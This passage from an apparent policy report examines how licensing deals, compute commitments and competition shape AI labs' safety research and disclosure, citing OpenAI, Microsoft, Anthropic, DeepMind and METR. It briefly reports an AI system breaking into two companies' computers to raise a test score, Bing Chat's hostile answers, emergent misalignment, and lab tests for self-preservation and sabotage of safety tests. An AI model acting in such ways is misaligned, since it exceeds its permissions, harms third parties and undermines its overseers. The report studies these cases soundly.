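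### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Figures for compute are much scarcer than figures for papers. The best known comes from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The pledge was vaguely worded. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total supply then tripled, keeping the promise in full would have taken less than 7% of the new total.

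According to these people, the team never got close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the compute shortage held back its more ambitious plans.

*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure and Kahn's account both come from people who had reason to be unhappy with the company, though Kahn's sources agreed on the main point and OpenAI did not reply to his questions.

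Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Fortune (2024) reported that by August at least eight more researchers who had worked on the safety of future AI had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. That month Altman said OpenAI was committed to using at least 20% of its compute for safety efforts across the whole company. Unlike the earlier promise of compute to the team, this one can include work on the filters and tests that every product needs.

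In response to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rely more on rigorous testing of models in development. Kahn contrasts this with the team's attempts to work out in theory how to make later, more powerful models safe. In the terms of the example, OpenAI moved effort from future systems to product safety.

Microsoft had little reason to object to the cuts. Its rights did not extend to AGI until the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, and Superalignment's results would have mattered most for systems that Microsoft had no right to use. There is no sign that Microsoft asked for the cuts, though, and Kahn's sources attribute them to OpenAI's own executives. It is more plausible that the deal contributed by limiting OpenAI's access to computing. Until January 2025 OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone for its computing, so it could not simply buy more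 elsewhere when its teams competed for chips.

Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the first group is right, part of the explanation for the shortage is a personal quarrel in which the team lost its most influential supporter.

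### Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat

Bing Chat is an example of a licensee rushing a release, unlike Superalignment, where the licensor cut back on safety research. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced that it was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. It opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list, and within a week users were reporting strange and hostile answers. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes a bot that was confused about what year it was. Ten days after the announcement, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation because long exchanges seemed to set off the worst behaviour.

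The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to an account reposted by Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model into Bing without more training because it might give inaccurate or unhinged replies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that the company had not launched on the first day he saw the model because it first had to "build a safety harness". He also suggested that some problems appear only when real users try a product, which is true, but OpenAI had foreseen the risk of inaccurate or unhinged replies.

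Microsoft had a lot to gain from launching early. Bing's traffic rose 15% after the launch, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The harm to Microsoft from a few weeks of bad publicity was small by comparison. The same is true for a licensee that would rather skip the test.

The licence mattered because it gave Microsoft a copy of the model and let it decide when to release it, while OpenAI could only advise. Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed that version, as Microsoft confirmed to *The New York Times* in 2024. A company that could use the model only through OpenAI's API could not have done this without OpenAI's knowledge.

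Microsoft was hurrying to compete with Google, which dominated search and had announced its own chatbot the day before Microsoft's event. Nadella said of Google that he wanted "people to know that we made them dance". OpenAI was also moving fast. In November 2022 it had released ChatGPT to the public so quickly that it surprised people at Microsoft.

A non-exclusive licence might not have led to a more careful launch. If Amazon or Google had also licensed the model, Microsoft would have had to worry about a rival releasing the same product first. Exclusivity removed that worry, leaving competition from companies with their own models.

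### Whether purchase commitments make slowing down harder

Purchase commitments can also pressure a laboratory by making it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a six-week delay would lose a laboratory 25 in sales, and the computers it needs for the work cost 20 over that time. The delay costs it 5 if it can cancel the computers, but the full 25 if it has to pay for them anyway.

The laboratory can reduce that loss by using the machines for something else. If it earns 15 by running older models on them for customers, the delay costs 10. Commitments therefore discourage leaving computers idle more than they discourage caution about one model. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it would probably have had other uses for the machines.

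Firm commitments also reduce the supplier's incentive to press for speed. A cloud company that receives its fee either way loses no computing revenue when a laboratory slows down, though it still loses whatever it would have made from reselling the new model and from its shares in the laboratory. Google's conditional funding for Anthropic adds pressure for speed, because a long delay could cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target.

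The two largest laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to spend $730.4 billion and $671.5 billion respectively, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts by the blog AIStockWire. The tally lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable under normal conditions. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so its commitments could be more or less binding than Anthropic's.

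OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn*). It also expected to use up $278 billion in cash, so it has to keep persuading investors that its sales will grow.

*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share filing of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion in obligations for computing and leases. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Many of its customers can leave with little notice.

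On 30 November, twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also temporarily stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public.

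At the time of the delay, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The second group alone is more than four times the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Some of these people will presumably work on safeguards for products, so it is unclear how much more research on future systems Anthropic will do.

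Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the decision. One day's price is weak evidence of what investors think about safety, particularly as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The share sale may have mattered more. It raised $81 billion, a record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), and a company with that much cash depends less on funding that comes with revenue targets.

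Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much it lost by the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent the time refining its models anyway. Another answered that moving researchers away from model-building is expensive, which seems right. In September, after an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, across all the leading companies.

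OpenAI has also paused model training. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the computers of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and the other company that paused each owe suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. The other company says it paused before any incident.

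These pauses show that the commitments allow a delay of a few weeks. A year-long pause would be much harder to sustain, because bills would keep coming due while the sales meant to cover them did not grow.

### Licence or competition

None of this evidence separates the effect of an exclusive licence from that of ordinary competition. The counts of papers compare companies with universities, or one subject with another, but do not compare laboratories by the terms of their licences. A company that had sold no licence would still prefer research that helps its products.

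Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives only weak evidence of how exclusive licensing affects safety research, because the two companies would probably have done different research under identical contracts. Microsoft had exclusive rights at OpenAI until April 2026, and no cloud provider has had them at Anthropic, but Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI largely because they wanted more emphasis on safety.

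The India test comes closest to being an effect of the licence itself, because Microsoft needed its own copy of the model to run it. But a non-exclusive licensee that controlled its own copy could have run the same test.

A better comparison is possible in principle. Murray and colleagues could measure the effect of DuPont's terms because the terms changed for some mice and not for others. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft stopped being exclusive on a known date, while other laboratories' contracts did not change. A researcher could compare the number of safety papers of each kind that OpenAI and the other laboratories published before and after that date. The result would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI took on Amazon as an investor and distributor in the same few months.

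### Money that does not come from a licensee

In the example, a public funder should not pay for the filter, because a company will. With 20 to spend, it would do best to fund the general method and the fault-finding test, which are worth 40 and 30 to people other than the licensee. Governments and foundations have funded both kinds of research.

Britain has the largest government programme of this kind. In 2023 it gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models and does its own research. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £1 million. Another British agency, ARIA, has a £59 million programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, which the 2024 mapping listed among the subjects companies would probably neglect.

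The American sums are smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million grant programme on safe AI, partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, another charity, offered $10 million the same month.

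Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have covered about 18 hours of that spending. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic spends most of the money on building models, and a lot of good safety research needs only small ones. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on large general-purpose models and found that academic institutions published an average of 7.9 each, compared with 8.7 for companies. Universities can evidently do research in the field, but on these budgets they can't train their own frontier models to study.

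Grants of computing time help a little. The National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that began in January 2024, gives researchers time on supercomputers and commercial clouds for work on safety and many other subjects. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that public researchers use.

Some of this independent support comes from the same companies that supply the laboratories. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud credits to the American pilot, and the chipmaker Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both back the Alignment Project. Credits that researchers can spend on any project give the donor much less influence than an exclusive licence would, but a researcher may still worry that publishing a damaging test of the donor's product will put future credits at risk.

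## Which safety research gets shared

A laboratory can complete safety research without sharing it. An exclusive licence might make laboratories more secretive, because a licensee pays partly for knowledge that its rivals lack. But competition and fear of misuse or lawsuits also give laboratories reasons to withhold research, whether or not they have sold a licence.

### What a laboratory can share

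Sharing costs the laboratory and its licensee different amounts, depending on what they share:

| What is shared | Example | Cost to the laboratory | Cost to the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Long conversations weaken a model's safeguards | Bad publicity, if the model is its own | Lost sales, if it sells that model |
| Methods | A way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests | Rivals copy the method | Rivals get free what it paid for |
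| The model, for study | Weights, or access to the model's inner workings | Theft, copying and misuse | Rivals may be able to run the model |
| Evidence about the laboratory's own risks | Internal test scores, records of a model's misbehaviour | Clues for rivals, and material for regulators and lawsuits | Delays to products, and a lower value for any shares it holds |

Suppose that by publishing a method, a laboratory would gain 7 through easier hiring and lose 5 in advantage over rivals. On its own, it would publish. If an exclusive licensee would lose 15 from publication, the two companies together would have a net loss of 13, so the licensee has good reason to insist on secrecy when it negotiates the contract.

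If the secret were worth 20 to the laboratory itself, the laboratory would not publish even without a licensee. The licence changes the decision only when the laboratory would gain from publishing but the licensee would lose more. The licence's effect is therefore hard to detect, because many valuable methods would stay secret under any contract.

### A method that makes a model safer and more capable

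Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, research IP covers confidential development methods, whatever their purpose. It would therefore include a training method that made a model both safer and more capable. Microsoft could use that method, but a university working on the same safety problem could not. This is an interpretation of the published terms. The full contract is secret, and nobody has reported such a case.

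If OpenAI published the method, the university could normally use it too, but the public terms don't show whether OpenAI needs Microsoft's consent to publish it.

In December 2024, while Microsoft's licence was exclusive, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method that improved both the safety and the quality of its product. It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The models became harder to trick and refused fewer harmless requests.

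OpenAI published the idea in a paper but kept the models' weights, to which Microsoft has rights. Outside researchers can learn the idea but have to rebuild it on another model. The licence evidently did not stop OpenAI from publishing the idea, and OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to keep the rest.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Google owns it, so no outside licensee can demand secrecy. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according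 to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind today's language models.

Competition explains the embargo, since six months is a long head start in AI, better than it explains why DeepMind reportedly also held back findings. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, these included work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither would have helped a rival build a better model, but the first would have embarrassed Google and the second might have provoked OpenAI to publish weaknesses in Google's models. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws and routinely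 published them after giving companies time to fix the problem.

The publication rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. According to Fortune (2026), Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The departures coincided with the rules, but Anthropic was also growing fast and could offer shares that were rising in value.

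At OpenAI, disputes over publication have mostly concerned the company's reputation. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of its board, co-wrote a paper that judged Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot more favourably than OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company. His objection was therefore partly about legal risk, though the paper used only public information.

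Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left a year later, partly to publish more freely. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's, but those limits had become too much for him. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that an economist had resigned over that reluctance.

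OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that departing employees had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition within days and released former employees from it. None of these accounts identifies Microsoft, OpenAI's licensee, as the source of the pressure, and they support the explanation that OpenAI was protecting its own reputation.

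### What laboratories share with each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they looked for flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's own models answered more and made more mistakes.

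Both companies let a rival publish the results of tests designed to find faults in their models, the kind of research a company has least reason to welcome. But the exercise was voluntary and covered models already on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the criticism of GPT-4o did the company less harm than it would have a few months earlier.

A dispute during the same weeks showed the limits of this cooperation. *Wired* reported in early August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking terms of service that forbid customers from using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. That exception suggests that Anthropic imposed the ban because of competition rather than any objection to safety testing.

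Laboratories also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws in models, attempts to misuse them, and dangerous new abilities. They have a good security reason for secrecy, because publishing a flaw can help attackers before anyone has fixed it. Antitrust law also gives competitors a reason to keep such exchanges narrow. But university researchers see only what the Forum chooses to publish.

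The laboratories have been more generous with tools for testing models:

- Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and a second version in January 2026. One AI model plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, also in October 2025, a model that sorts content according to a safety policy that the user writes.
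- DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for studying what happens inside its open Gemma models.

A laboratory loses little by sharing a testing tool, because the tool does not make a rival's model more capable and the laboratory benefits when others improve it. DeepMind released its tools after tightening its publication rules, so the rules have not stopped all sharing of safety work. But Gemma Scope 2 works on the Gemma models, not on Gemini, DeepMind's strongest, because outsiders do not have Gemini's weights.

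### What METR saw at Anthropic

A laboratory can also show its evidence to an outsider who promises not to publish all of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not releasing everything relevant to its safety work: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company has instead begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

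The fullest example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

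In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details were confidential and might help rival developers speed up.

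The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Without it, readers must rely mainly on benchmark scores, which support several estimates. METR's main analysis of the scores gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable ways of analyzing them give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Readers cannot check whether the redacted evidence justifies a figure of two rather than 1.4.

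Anthropic's risk report shows why the details matter. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was accurate, but it suggested a speedup further below two than the private version did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

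Competition is the best-supported explanation for the redactions. Anthropic gave it as the reason, and forecasts of training progress would be of little use to a criminal. No cloud company is known to hold an exclusive licence from Anthropic, and nothing links the redactions to Anthropic's suppliers. Legal caution may also have contributed, because Anthropic had filed to sell shares ten days before METR published.

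Anthropic can also defend the redactions on safety grounds. If faster AI development is dangerous, as its chief executive argues, then publishing ways to speed it up is dangerous too. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic would have reason to make the same redactions for safety or for commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

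Neither argument explains another gap as well. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR reached a conclusion. Rivals would have learned little about how to train a model from a percentage, but the public could have compared Anthropic's practice with OpenAI's broken promise of 20% for safety. The check may simply have been difficult, since much research serves both purposes.

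Earlier reviews had fewer problems with redaction. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by AI models justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic has not necessarily become more secretive, because the earlier reports were about whether models might act against their developers. Evidence on that is less useful to a competitor than evidence on how to do research faster.

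An evaluator in this position also depends on the company it judges. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, the same problem the corn scientists had with seed companies. For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions in the November assessment as a condition of getting one at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without necessarily revealing it to rivals.

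Publishing late can also leave the public without safety evidence when a model is released. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a company tested a model. Fortune (2025) reports that a simplified six-page version followed three weeks later, although Google had promised at an international summit to report on its models' risks. British lawmakers called the delay a breach of trust. Google had no licensee to satisfy, so the rush to release a competitive model is a more likely cause than exclusive licensing.

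### Testing without permission

Most researchers have no agreement with a laboratory and use the same products as everyone else. The terms of service typically forbid reverse-engineering a model or getting around its safeguards, which many safety tests involve. The laboratory can close violators' accounts and might sue them. Researchers who use a model through a cloud company also have to follow that company's terms.

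These rules have a security purpose, because a researcher who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent looks much like a criminal asking the same question. They can also protect a company from criticism. The artist Reid Southen lost several accounts with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could reproduce frames from films. The images were potential evidence of copyright infringement, so legal risk was a likely motive too.

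In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. A company that did not want to decide who counts as a researcher could leave that to an independent body. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. The promise not to close accounts matters more in practice, because companies rarely sue researchers but can suspend an account in seconds.

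Progress has been slow and partial. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks, because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promised not to retaliate against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's policy on disclosing flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The promise doesn't cover researchers whom a company has not accepted as evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt.

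Even a researcher with a secure account may not know which model is answering. In June 2026 Anthropic released a version of its most capable model that passed some requests to a weaker model without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company agreed to notify users after they complained. Before that, a researcher testing how the strong model handled dangerous requests could have unknowingly been measuring the weaker one.

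### Government institutes

Governments can ask for more than a customer gets, but the British government still depends on the companies' goodwill. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI described in October 2025 how they had worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The British institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, and City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes a minister calling it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber".

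That September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations had access. Anthropic gave no reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 that week.

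British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, and there is some support for this. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that in June the administration had used export controls to cut foreign governments off from Anthropic's best models. Competition is a poor explanation, since the institute sells no models and had tested Anthropic's earlier ones. Pressure from Washington, or fear of it, fits the record best, but nobody has confirmed it.

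Outsiders can't easily judge how often such gaps occur. When the British government was asked in January 2026 which laboratories had submitted their latest models, it replied that it does not give a "running commentary" on its testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Open weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can keep testing it without anyone's permission. The company cannot stop the tests by closing an account or swapping in a weaker model, and the researcher can study the network's internal workings as well as its answers.

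Research on emergent misalignment shows what each kind of access makes possible. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, using a service that OpenAI sells for customising its models. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance saying that AI should enslave people. They found a weaker version of the effect in open models. Customers could discover this but could not look inside GPT-4o to find the cause. OpenAI could, and in June it reported patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to a toxic persona and could predict the behaviour. Other academics meanwhile looked for the cause in open models, which they could examine in full.

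Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can train the safeguards away. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to see how much harm a malicious user could do. METR's *Updates* lists a review of that work, with METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response. Security is therefore a credible reason to keep the strongest models closed, although the laboratories also have a commercial reason, since closed models are what they sell.

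The published evidence that licence duties cause secrecy is also strongest for open weights. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI said it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". The word "now" implies that the earlier contract restricted such releases, so OpenAI presumably had Microsoft's agreement when it released gpt-oss that August. Neither company has explained the criteria. If they set a maximum capability, the contract with Microsoft would have kept outside researchers from getting the weights of OpenAI's strongest models even if OpenAI had wanted to share them. If they set a minimum, the restriction would have mattered much less for safety research. The April 2026 announcement did not mention open weights, so the criteria may still apply.

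## Licence terms meant to protect a mission

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract limited what OpenAI could release as open weights. A licensor can also restrict the licensee, or keep some rights, so that a deal it signs for money does not defeat the purpose of the research. These terms protect the mission only if someone can enforce them and has a reason to.

### Rights that universities hold back

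A university that grants an exclusive licence usually reserves the right to keep using the invention in its own research, and often lets other nonprofit institutions use it too. Without that right, an American university that studied its own discovery could be infringing its licensee's rights, because US patent law has almost no exemption for research. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a physicist who had left Duke sued it for continuing to run laser equipment covered by his patents. The appeals court held that research is part of a university's business even when it earns nothing, because it educates students and attracts grants.

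The university can use this right without going to court. Its scientists carry on working, and the licensee has no claim against them. But the right is only a permission, so a careful university also reserves the right to share samples and data.

A limit to one field of use is nearly as easy to enforce. A company that sells outside its field infringes the patent, just as if it had no licence, and the university can sue. The protection depends on how the contract defines the field. The Broad Institute, a research centre founded by Harvard and MIT, gave the company Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use its CRISPR gene-editing patents in human medicines. No company could work on all of the roughly 20,000 human genes, so the Broad kept the right to license other companies to work on genes that Editas is not pursuing and has no plan to pursue.

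Contreras explains that many licences also require the company to develop the invention by set dates or lose its exclusivity. Only the university can enforce these duties, and the survey of university officers found that licensing offices do cancel licences over missed obligations.

Courts may give some help to a university that forgets to set dates. In a 1917 New York case, the fashion designer Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon had given an agent the exclusive right to market her name under a contract that did not oblige him to do anything. The court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, since otherwise she would have been at his mercy. But in *Permanence v. Kennametal* (1990), an appeals court refused to infer such a duty because the licensee had paid a substantial sum in advance. An upfront fee that deters a company from shelving an invention can therefore also lead a court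 to refuse to infer a duty to develop it, so the contract needs to state that duty.

The right to publish after a short review is the weakest of these protections when the university is unwilling to defend it. Betty Dong's contract did not include this right, and her university would not defend her against Boots. American export law now gives universities their own reason to insist on the right to publish. Basic research that scientists are free to publish is exempt from export controls, but a university can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication. It might then need a government licence before a foreign student could work on the project. A brief delay to check for patentable inventions does not affect the exemption.

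In 2007, the Association of American Medical Colleges and eleven American research universities, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the University of California, put most of these practices into a statement called "Nine Points to Consider". It asks universities to reserve research rights for all nonprofit institutions, set development duties for licensees, and license research tools as widely as possible. It also advises against giving a licensee rights to future improvements, because this can commit a scientist's later work to that licensee. Microsoft's licence, which covers models that OpenAI will not build for years, is an extreme example of what the universities wanted to avoid.

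Nobody can enforce the Nine Points, and a university that ignores them risks only criticism. It is unclear how much they changed.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some licensors use their patents to prevent harm. When the Broad licensed CRISPR to Monsanto for use in agriculture in 2016, it forbade three uses:

- **Gene drives.** A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, which can spread a change through a whole wild population.
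- **Sterile seeds.** Farmers could not save them and would have to buy new ones every year.
- **Tobacco for human use.** The Broad did not want its technology to help sell a harmful product.

The Broad's licence to Monsanto was non-exclusive, so a licensor can impose such limits without giving up control to one company. If a licensee built a gene drive, the Broad could end the licence and sue for patent infringement without proving that the drive had harmed anyone or waiting for a government to regulate the technology.

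The ban applies only to companies that need the Broad's patents, and only until the patents expire. Universities and nonprofits, which do most gene drive research, can use the Broad's CRISPR tools without a commercial licence. Monsanto also gave up little by accepting the ban. It had promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and a gene drive is a poor product because it spreads without anyone buying more. As a result, no licensee has stood to lose much money by obeying the Broad's terms.

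### The AGI clause

OpenAI's best-known protective term threatened its licensee with a large loss. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, so OpenAI's charity could keep it off the market if that served the public better. Only OpenAI could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

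OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is hard to use as a contract term because two experts could disagree about whether a system meets it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the definition changed. The Information reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

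This definition was easier to measure but protected the mission less. Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay those investors everything they were owed. A system could be dangerous long before it was that profitable, and Microsoft would still have a licence to it.

The October 2025 agreement changed the clause in three ways. First, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own judgement. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria.

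Second, Microsoft's rights to models and products would now cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say what the guardrails were, who would judge whether they were appropriate, or how disagreements would be settled. Unless the confidential contract is more specific, OpenAI would find it hard to prove a breach.

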